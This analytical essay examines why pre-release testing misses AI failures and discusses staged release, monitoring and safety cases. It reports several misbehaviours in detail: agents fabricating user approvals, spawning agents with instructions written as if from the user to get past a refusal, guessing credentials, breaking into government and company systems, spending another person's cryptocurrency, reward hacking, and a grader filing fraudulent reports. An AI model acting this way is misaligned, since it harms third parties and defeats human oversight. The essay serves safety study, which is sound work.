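A safeguard can work at the start of a conversation and fail later in it. OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* in August 2025, after several people had used ChatGPT during acute crises. The company said its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, then give an answer that broke its safety rules after many more messages. OpenAI's explanation was that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows.

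OpenAI was already testing how its models answered questions about suicide. The model would have passed a test that covered only its first few replies, because those replies included a hotline.

Long conversations would produce more failures even if the safeguards did not weaken. Suppose each reply has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, however long the conversation has lasted. A conversation with 10 replies then has about a 1% chance of containing an unsafe one, and a conversation with 500 replies has a 39% chance. Testers need to compare the failure rate per reply early and late in the conversation to find out whether a safeguard weakens. A developer could fix weakening by reminding the model of its rules, but a constant failure rate requires a better safeguard throughout.

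OpenAI's later measurements are encouraging but hard to compare. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that new safeguards had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. If the 50% figure means that the share of safe responses rose by half, that share was at most two thirds beforehand, far below 95%.

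The two sets of tests probably differed in difficulty. OpenAI designed the 2026 conversations to be challenging, with a risk that becomes clear only gradually. The company published no starting or final rates for them, so readers can tell that the safeguards improved but not how often they still fail.

Some risks are spread over several conversations. A user might show signs of distress in one chat and ask for dangerous information in another, where the request by itself looks harmless. OpenAI now has a separate model write short "safety summaries" of worrying context, which ChatGPT can use in later chats for a limited time. On GPT-5.5 Instant, these summaries improved safe responses across conversations by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

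The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT overcautious with someone who is not at risk, or leave out something important about someone who is. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries rarely make ordinary answers worse, though OpenAI also relied on preferences when it misjudged GPT-4o.

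### Long agent tasks

Agents can also lose instructions during long tasks. When the record of a task becomes too long for a model to read at once, the software replaces older parts with a summary, a process called compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction such as "don't change the live database", the agent may continue without it. Anthropic acknowledges in its September 2026 system card that compaction can change how models act. Its automated audit simulates compaction but has limited coverage of very long tasks.

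An agent that works longer also meets more obstacles, and may respond to them badly. Anthropic gave its models computer tasks that began at a login screen, without giving them a password. Every Claude model then in use tried to guess or obtain credentials in every run. Mythos 5.1 tried more serious workarounds in about 20% of runs.

The company traced this behaviour to training. Some practice tasks had presented the same obstacle, and models had earned rewards by guessing common passwords or creating new access keys. Anthropic had tried to find such loopholes before using the tasks, but the older models it used for these checks weren't capable enough to discover some of them. It also hadn't rechecked old tasks after improving its methods. When it audited all its computer-use environments, about half either rewarded cheating or made it possible, and Anthropic took them out of future training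 until it could improve them.

This problem could recur with each new model, because a developer can only check a training task with the models it already has. Anthropic says giving a weaker model much more computing time and better instructions lets it find more of the loopholes a stronger model would exploit. The weaker model should then miss fewer loopholes, but it will probably still miss some.

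### Rare behaviour at high volume

Anthropic also monitors how its models behave when its own staff use them. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Fable 5.1 got around a restriction to finish a task. A completion is one response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds in one job. In one case, the software required a user's explicit approval before deleting something, and Fable 5.1 supplied an approval the user had never written. In other cases, it tried to get past safety checks that were faulty or that it apparently treated as unfair. Fewer than 0.001% of completions involved plans to start other agents with their permission checks switched off.

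The table applies these rates to two invented volumes, one for a company that uses agents heavily and one for a large public service.

| Behaviour | 100,000 completions a day | 10 million completions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around a restriction (under 0.01%) | Fewer than 10 a day | Fewer than 1,000 a day |
| Starting agents without permission checks (under 0.001%) | Fewer than 1 a day | Fewer than 100 a day |

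The rate per job could be much higher than the rate per completion. If a job takes 200 completions and each has an independent 0.01% chance of going wrong, about 2% of jobs contain at least one failure. The failures probably cluster in a few difficult jobs, which would make the share smaller.

These counts are upper limits on what the monitoring flagged, and many of the events did no harm. A separate classifier blocked several of the attempts Anthropic describes, and in every case Anthropic found, the model was trying to finish the user's task. But the monitoring works from records after the event and can miss things. Anthropic's staff also use the model differently from most customers, so the rates may not apply elsewhere.

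Pre-release tests would struggle to find this behaviour, partly because it is rare and partly because several of the examples began when a safeguard broke. One happened during an outage of the classifier that approves an agent's actions. Another happened when a malfunctioning security check blocked all of the agent's version-control commands, which programmers use to save and share changes to code. These situations would not arise in a test environment where everything works, but developers could create them by breaking their own safeguards one at a time and observing what the agent does.

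### Agents in other people's systems

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents had done something unauthorised. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June, but that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The best-documented cases involved internal models or models under test, so they are not strictly failures after release. They still belong here because the agents had ordinary tasks, nobody was attacking them, and they got into real systems.

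The Medicare case is the best documented. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said no personal information was believed to have been accessed.

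OpenAI noticed the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and had documented it by August 12, almost eight weeks after it happened. Four weeks later, it emailed Services Australia at an address where the public reports security flaws. The agency's security team found the message about 36 hours after it was sent. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator nine days after OpenAI's email.

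In another case from June, an agent bypassed the access controls on an unnamed government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In its written reasoning, the agent repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical. This happened during a test in which an automated grader scored the agent's research. The grader marked some answers right and others wrong, but did not consistently flag how the agent had obtained them.

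A grader that checks only answers can make this behaviour more common. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argues that a scoring program that misses cheating rewards it and makes it more likely. Replacing the grader with a better model may not be enough, since OpenAI's most recent case, from October 6, involved a grader that tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

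On June 26, a third agent, from the GPT-5.6 Sol family, needed to make a payment to complete a task. It found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and used it, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered this in September. The company says it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and now monitors all such activity for misbehaviour.

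### When testing causes the harm

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting an unknown software flaw, and had then got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In response, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations.

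All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told that the network was simulated and had no internet connection, but it did have one because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the environment.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
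|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the system was real in every run, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to get further into one company | Considered the possibility, then decided it was in a simulation |
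| Internal research model, one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Here the models mistook a real environment for a test, or knew it was real and treated it as part of the exercise. This differs from the usual worry about evaluation awareness, which is that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet connection were real. It then abandoned this conclusion, partly because the computer's date was in 2026, which it took as evidence that the environment was staged.

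The earliest incidents were in April, but Anthropic found all three only on July 24, the day after it began its review. It managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity. The software registry's automatic security system removed the malicious package after about an hour, but that alone did not alert Anthropic. The September system card says that external evaluators caught the disclosed incidents, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account in July.

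Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and four of the six came from the same exercise. Anthropic usually checked only a sample of its test transcripts. If reviewers had picked a tenth of them at random, they would have had about a 47% chance of seeing at least one of the six. They would still have had to recognise that the target was real.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company's new rules require several layers. Testers should confirm that the environment is sealed, check that the task is solvable, monitor the model as it works, and phrase limits as instructions. If the network turns out to be open, the instruction "you should not access the internet" still applies, whereas the statement "you do not have internet access" is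 false.

A sealed network would not have prevented every incident. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

It is debatable how much these incidents reveal about released products. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, points out in CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* that the recent escapes happened in tests of what models can do with the guardrails off. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. This is plausible for hacking, which its classifiers are designed to detect. But the models still had their ordinary safety training, which did not stop five of the six runs. An agent with the same tendencies could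 cause harm in an area the classifiers don't cover.

Both companies later published fuller accounts. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the companies put much of the blame on small operational mistakes and on tasks so difficult, or even impossible, that the agents cheated. To test a related explanation, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which models could cheat or had done so. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same simulations.

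The experiment is good evidence that flawed training tasks can produce this sort of behaviour, but it used a much higher concentration of them than normal training does. Anthropic doesn't think they were the only cause. It also found that its automated monitors had correctly flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false positives. With GPT-4o, people had noticed a problem, but OpenAI trusted its metrics instead. In both cases the company had a warning but no reliable way to tell it from the many false alarms.

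The incidents also delayed other testing. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. A developer that stops dangerous tests avoids the harm they might cause, but learns less about the model it is preparing to release.

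Testers can overlook what a model has done, even in a contained environment. After an outside partner caught Anthropic's newest model reading files beyond its test environment, the partner searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had earlier used the same flaw unnoticed.

### Many agents at once

Some problems appear only when many agents work at once. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. People had edited the site only about 20 times in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

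OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and said that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. Later that month it published six more cases, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

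Outside researchers then traced the agents to other sites. Agents had exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing pages while working together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. They had also made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help one another, according to Fortune (2026). At Vanderbilt University, agents requested a single news page tens of thousands of times and, in the process, wrote one user's access key into a public log.

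A test of one agent probably wouldn't expose any of this. One agent leaving a note on an abandoned wiki does little damage and might not count as a failure. The note becomes useful when other agents read it and reply, and the traffic becomes a burden when thousands of agents do this.

An agent can also use other agents to get around a safeguard. In one case Anthropic found while monitoring its own staff's use, an agent working under Fable 5.1 refused to post a code review because the instruction had not come directly from the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new agent, gave it instructions written as if the user were speaking, and told it not to ask for confirmation. Another safeguard blocked the command. Testing only the first agent would have shown a correct refusal but not Fable 5.1's attempt to get around it.

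A team of agents might also be less careful than a single agent, despite having more chances to catch a mistake, if each member leaves the checking to the others. Suppose an agent working alone fails to check for a certain danger in 10% of tasks. If each member of a team of five fails to check in 70% of tasks, independently of the others, nobody checks in 17% of tasks. A safety result for one arrangement of agents may therefore not hold when a customer arranges the same agents differently.

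Anthropic's automated audit only approximates groups of agents. The investigator model plays any other agents, which the company acknowledges may not reproduce how real groups behave. The company describes its coverage of such scenarios as "relatively thin".

### Why the tests missed these failures

Rarity explains only some of these failures. GPT-4o's flattery was common enough that users exposed it within days, and Claude models tried to get past the login screen every time. Rarity mattered more for Anthropic's six runs and for the restrictions that Fable 5.1 evaded. Running more trials and forecasting rare behaviour would help in those cases, if somebody also checks the results closely enough to recognise a failure.

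Testers can plan for long conversations, but running them is expensive. A thousand conversations with 500 replies each require half a million replies, 500 times as many as a thousand single-reply tests. Someone also has to write the user's side, and a simulated user may not behave like a person in distress. OpenAI has developed evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health, which should catch more of these failures than single-answer tests.

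Interactions between parts are harder to plan for because there are so many combinations. OpenAI had tested several of the changes in its GPT-4o update separately, and each looked beneficial, but its early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. A safeguard can also have side effects. When a request to Fable 5.1 is blocked, an older model answers it instead, and sometimes agrees to things that Fable 5.1 would have refused. In its audit, Anthropic therefore rated the product with this safeguard as slightly less aligned than the model without it.

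People also change how they use a system after its developer has designed the tests. By 2025, many users were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI says it saw less of a year earlier. Test questions written then would have given such requests too little weight. Developers can update their tests from recent conversations, but only after the new use has begun.

The remaining failures involved behaviour that developers either had not thought of or had not turned into a test. OpenAI already knew enough about sycophancy to have caught it, but had no test for it. Developers probably had not thought that the agents would use an abandoned wiki as a message board, and it is difficult to see what would have led a tester to look for that.

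For such cases, Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, proposes having a reasoning model read real conversations, identify user reactions that suggest something went wrong, and try to work out what the problem was. The method's main advantage over an ordinary test is that nobody has to define the failure in advance. It should work best when a failure annoys or surprises people. It would probably have done less well with GPT-4o, whose flattery many users enjoyed, or with an agent that broke into a government website while doing research for a user who saw only the finished work.

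## Staged release as a continuation of testing

Some failures appear only when real people use a system, so a developer may stage the release, giving access first to a small or vetted group and widening it as evidence accumulates.

Most of the benefit of staged release comes while the developer is fixing a problem. Suppose a safeguard fails once in 100,000 requests, and the developer notices after ten failures and needs three days to fix it.

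| | Full release, 10 million requests a day | 1% of traffic, 100,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a day | 100 | 1 |
| Time until the tenth failure | 2.4 hours | 10 days |
| Further failures during the fix | 300 | 3 |
| Total failures | 310 | 13 |

The developer takes 100 times as long to find the problem in the smaller stage, but far fewer failures happen while it works on the fix. Rarer failures may not appear during that stage at all. A failure that occurs once in 10 million requests would happen about once a day after full release, but a developer that spent a month at 1% of traffic would have a 74% chance of never seeing it.

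### Sources of evidence after the last test

Developers usually release a model to vetted organisations first. These organisations use it for real work, so within days or weeks they can find mistakes, unexpected abilities and harmless requests that the safeguards block. Their use is a poor test of how well the safeguards resist misuse, because the developer chose organisations that were unlikely to attempt it.

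A small random share of traffic resembles the public much more closely. It can expose a common failure within hours if the developer measures the right thing. OpenAI failed to do so in its trial of the flattering GPT-4o update. Attackers may be missing from such a group, because someone would need about 100 accounts to expect one of them to fall in a random 1%, and waiting for the full release is easier.

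Logs let a developer look for patterns that don't show up in any single request. The search can take days or weeks, and some of the harm may happen before it is finished. In the 2025 spying campaign that used Claude Code, some of the break-ins had already happened by the time Anthropic detected the group responsible.

A standing bounty pays outsiders to report bypasses and can run for as long as the product does. Someone who finds a new jailbreak might report it within hours or never, depending on what else they could do with it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what an amateur attacker might pay.

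That developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly found attacks. In practice, fixes can take longer. Fable 5 returned with a retrained classifier 19 days after its suspension, though the date may have depended on the government's controls. Retraining is better at stopping the reported attack than variations on it, and the developer has to test the new classifier again.

### Harms that come too fast

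None of these measures helps much with harm that is done before anyone responds. When Mythos 5 published a malicious software package during a test, the registry removed it after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. Similarly, banning an account prevents further answers, but the user still has any dangerous instructions they have already read.

For harms like these, the developer has to block the dangerous uses in advance and relax the restrictions later. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, for example, it sent most biology questions to a weaker model until it had a better classifier.

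Releasing a model's weights is the hardest case because the developer cannot recall, monitor or patch the copies. The developer can first offer the model through its own service and collect logs and bounty reports, but before releasing the weights it needs evidence strong enough to justify a permanent release.

### AI prescriptions in Utah

A one-year medical pilot that began on October 5, 2026 has unusually explicit stages. Utah is letting an AI system from Nolla Health issue initial prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system uses facial images and medical information from the patient to choose only from preapproved treatments. It prescribes only creams and other topical drugs, and does not treat severe acne.

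ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Four weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
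| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect | None given |

Accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as covering roughly the next 500 patients, which would bring the total to about 600.

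If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors is 3% by the rule of three. The bound falls to 0.6% after 500 clean cases and 0.5% after 600. A rate of 0.6% would mean 300 serious errors among 50,000 patients. These figures assume that the physicians notice every serious error. If they catch only 80%, the bounds after 100 and 500 cases rise to 3.75% and 0.75%.

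To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The absence of adverse events in the first stage is weak evidence of how safe the AI is alone, because two physicians screen everything it prescribes. Their agreement with it is more informative, but 100 cases give only a rough estimate. A system with a true agreement rate of 93% would have a 29% chance of scoring at least 95 out of 100.

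Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases, so the requirement is slightly below its reported performance. The Utah Office of AI Policy set a higher standard for Legion Health, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, requiring more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. The difference may be reasonable, since two physicians can disagree about which acne cream to try first without either being wrong.

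Agreement also depends on who is judging. In an earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's decisions on renewing prescriptions, rising to 97% after a second physician reviewed the cases, according to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* Under a 95% requirement, the system would pass only with the second figure.

Nolla's third stage is much less sensitive. Suppose it treats 1,000 patients a month and makes serious errors in 0.6% of cases. The monthly sample of 100 has only a 47% chance of including at least one of the six errors. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is about 10%.

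Reports from patients should catch some of the rest. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says companies must report severe adverse events within 24 hours, and the system then goes back to full physician review. This should work well for a bad skin reaction, but less well if a patient has a different condition and assumes the acne is slow to clear. If the pilot advances as fast as its rules allow, it will reach the third stage after 12 weeks, before slower harms have had time to appear.

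The pilot can tolerate these gaps partly because its drugs are low-risk. The Utah office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. A possible serious-error rate of 3% would be much more worrying for heart medication than for acne cream.

### Anthropic's releases in 2026

Anthropic also began with a vetted group, releasing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to cyberdefenders and companies that maintain critical software. It said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. In June, it gave Mythos 5 to the same partners and released Fable 5, with more safeguards, to the public.

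The first stage gave defenders time to find and fix software flaws before the public had a model of similar strength. That reduces the harm from a later bypass, even if the safeguards are no better. But the partners' work was weak evidence about whether Fable 5's safeguards would hold, because the partners needed the abilities those safeguards block and had little reason to behave like attackers.

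Some customers tested Fable 5 early, but Anthropic then released it everywhere on a single day. Its announcement set out stages for subscribers, but these were meant to manage demand for computing power. Releasing the model to a small share of users for a week first might have exposed the bypass that Amazon reported, since the technique was an ordinary programming request. It's less clear that this would have prevented the suspension, because officials could have objected to the same finding in a smaller release.

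With the June launch, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. It says the records will help it detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and reduce false positives. It promises not to train new models on the data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

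A month of records lets investigators connect requests that look harmless individually. They can also check whether anyone has recently used a newly reported jailbreak. But if an attacker spreads a project evenly over 90 days, the records never hold more than about a third of it, unless Anthropic has already flagged the account and kept more. Some incidents also take longer than a month to discover. OpenAI documented its agent's Medicare breach almost eight weeks after it happened, by which time a 30-day log would have been deleted.

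In November, Anthropic stopped general releases of new frontier models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei explaining that the company's misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. He said the pause had delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

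*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also covers a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. That delay postpones new abilities, whereas the release pause keeps existing abilities from the public until the safeguards improve.

The November pause is a good example of a release stage that a product can fail. Anthropic lost sales by pausing, which makes the pause more convincing than a promise to be careful. But outsiders can't judge whether the company resumes releases at the right time unless they know what standard the classifiers have to meet.

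### Safety cases

A developer has to combine all this evidence into a decision about release. One way is to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this definition from the UK Ministry of Defence. The argument can rest on tests of the model's abilities if the model cannot do anything dangerous. Otherwise, the developer has to show that the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

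Clymer and colleagues work through an example of the harder case. Their hypothetical developer wants to show that its AI assistant does not raise the expected harm from one kind of misuse above a chosen threshold. It estimates the risk as follows:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that an attacker would need answered.
2. Red teamers try to get answers from the protected model. The developer records how much each person obtains for the time spent, and grades each answer against what the unprotected model would give.
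3. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around an account ban. The main team's accounts stay open, but the developer adds this time whenever it would have banned one.
4. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they are willing to spend, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a success would do.

The annual risk is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

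Here, a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from each success. p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers. The developer calculates R with the protected model available, then subtracts the risk that would exist without any model.

In this calculation, safeguards reduce risk by taking up attackers' time. Suppose an attacker with an unprotected model has a 1% chance of success after one month. If getting past the safeguards takes another two months, the attacker needs three months to reach the same 1% chance, and many attackers will have given up by then.

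An invented example with 100 attackers a year shows how the parts combine:

| Time an attacker will spend | Attackers | Success without the model | Success with the unprotected model | Success with the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Three months | 30 | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| Six months | 10 | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.35 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

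The protected model adds 0.35 expected successes a year, compared with 2.45 for the unprotected one. The developer multiplies 0.35 by the damage from each success and compares the result with its threshold.

Response time matters because the safeguards may stop working after release. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, attackers can use the model as if it had no safeguards. Expected successes in the example then rise from 0.7 to 2.8 a year, but gradually, because attackers still need time to carry out their plans. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk crossed the threshold three months after such a jailbreak appeared. A developer that could fix the problem or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time.

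The three-month figure depends on the simulation's settings, and Clymer and colleagues call their one-month limit arbitrary. They assume that attackers need at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm, and they leave the problem of faster attacks open.

The weakest inputs are those red teaming cannot measure: the number of attackers, their persistence and the damage they could do. If 20 of the 60 people expected to quit after one month instead keep going for six, the added risk in the example more than doubles, from 0.35 to 0.75, even though the red-team results are the same. If the estimated number of attackers is ten times too low, the estimated risk is too.

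The red-team results can also mislead. The argument requires the testers to be more capable on average than the amateurs it covers, but one expert who posts a jailbreak online can help every amateur. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working after release and has it search social media and black markets for new methods.

The argument also depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use. Clymer and colleagues defended this assumption partly by arguing that models in 2025 didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably. That defence looks weaker now that Anthropic has found signs of models recognising tests without stating it. Their other reason still seems sound for this kind of misuse, since even a model with bad goals would have little motive to help an amateur build a weapon.

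Clymer and colleagues call their risk calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is still better than none. That seems right if the developer publishes the inputs, so that critics can see which ones the decision depends on. If the developer published only a single risk figure, readers could mistake guesses for measurements.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that staged release turns the public into test subjects. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, partly because they worried the AI would renew prescriptions without enough oversight. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal.

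This design answers the concern about current patients better than the concern about later ones. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". The pilot gives up continuous review deliberately, because its purpose is to find out whether the AI can work with less supervision. The case for allowing this depends on whether the early stages provide enough evidence and how quickly the state would notice a problem later.

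Nolla's patients have some protection because they give informed consent and can message a physician at any time. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs. Consent offers much less protection with general-purpose models. A criminal could use a new model to attack the computers of a hospital that never agreed to take part in the release. Developers can reasonably reply that releasing the model to everyone at once would expose more people, but this only supports a staged release if the model should be released at all.

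Small groups of early users also differ from the public. Nolla's pilot covers adults in Utah with mild or moderate acne, and its chief medical adviser hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13. A clean record with adults would not show that the system is safe for teenagers. Anthropic's vetted defenders differ from the public in skill and motives.

A developer or regulator can respond by counting the evidence separately for each new group. Utah did this in the Doctronic pilot. The system originally had to complete 250 prescriptions in total before moving to the next phase, but now each group of medications needs its own 250. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups, each would have had only 25. Even with no serious errors in those 25, a group's true rate of serious errors could have been as high as 11%, compared with 1.2% after 250 prescriptions with none. The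 new rule gives much better evidence about each group but takes longer.

Commercial pressure discourages such delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that competition can lead companies to lower their standards, but argues that a company can also lead others to raise theirs by showing that responsible practices are possible. Anthropic's release pause is some evidence that a leading company will accept delays, but weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

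Fixed requirements make it harder to shorten a stage. Nolla must meet minimum periods and get the state's written approval, and the Utah office says a company that misses a benchmark can't advance. But a company may still influence the evidence. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's early results came from reviews by its own physicians. The state has since started an independent review.

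No equivalent regulator decides when Anthropic may resume a paused release. The company has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, what it calls "employee-like access", which should help them notice if it cuts a stage short. Amodei has also suggested a law that would let a federal centre decide when a pause in training is warranted. If such a law covered releases too, a company under pressure to launch would no longer decide alone when to pause.
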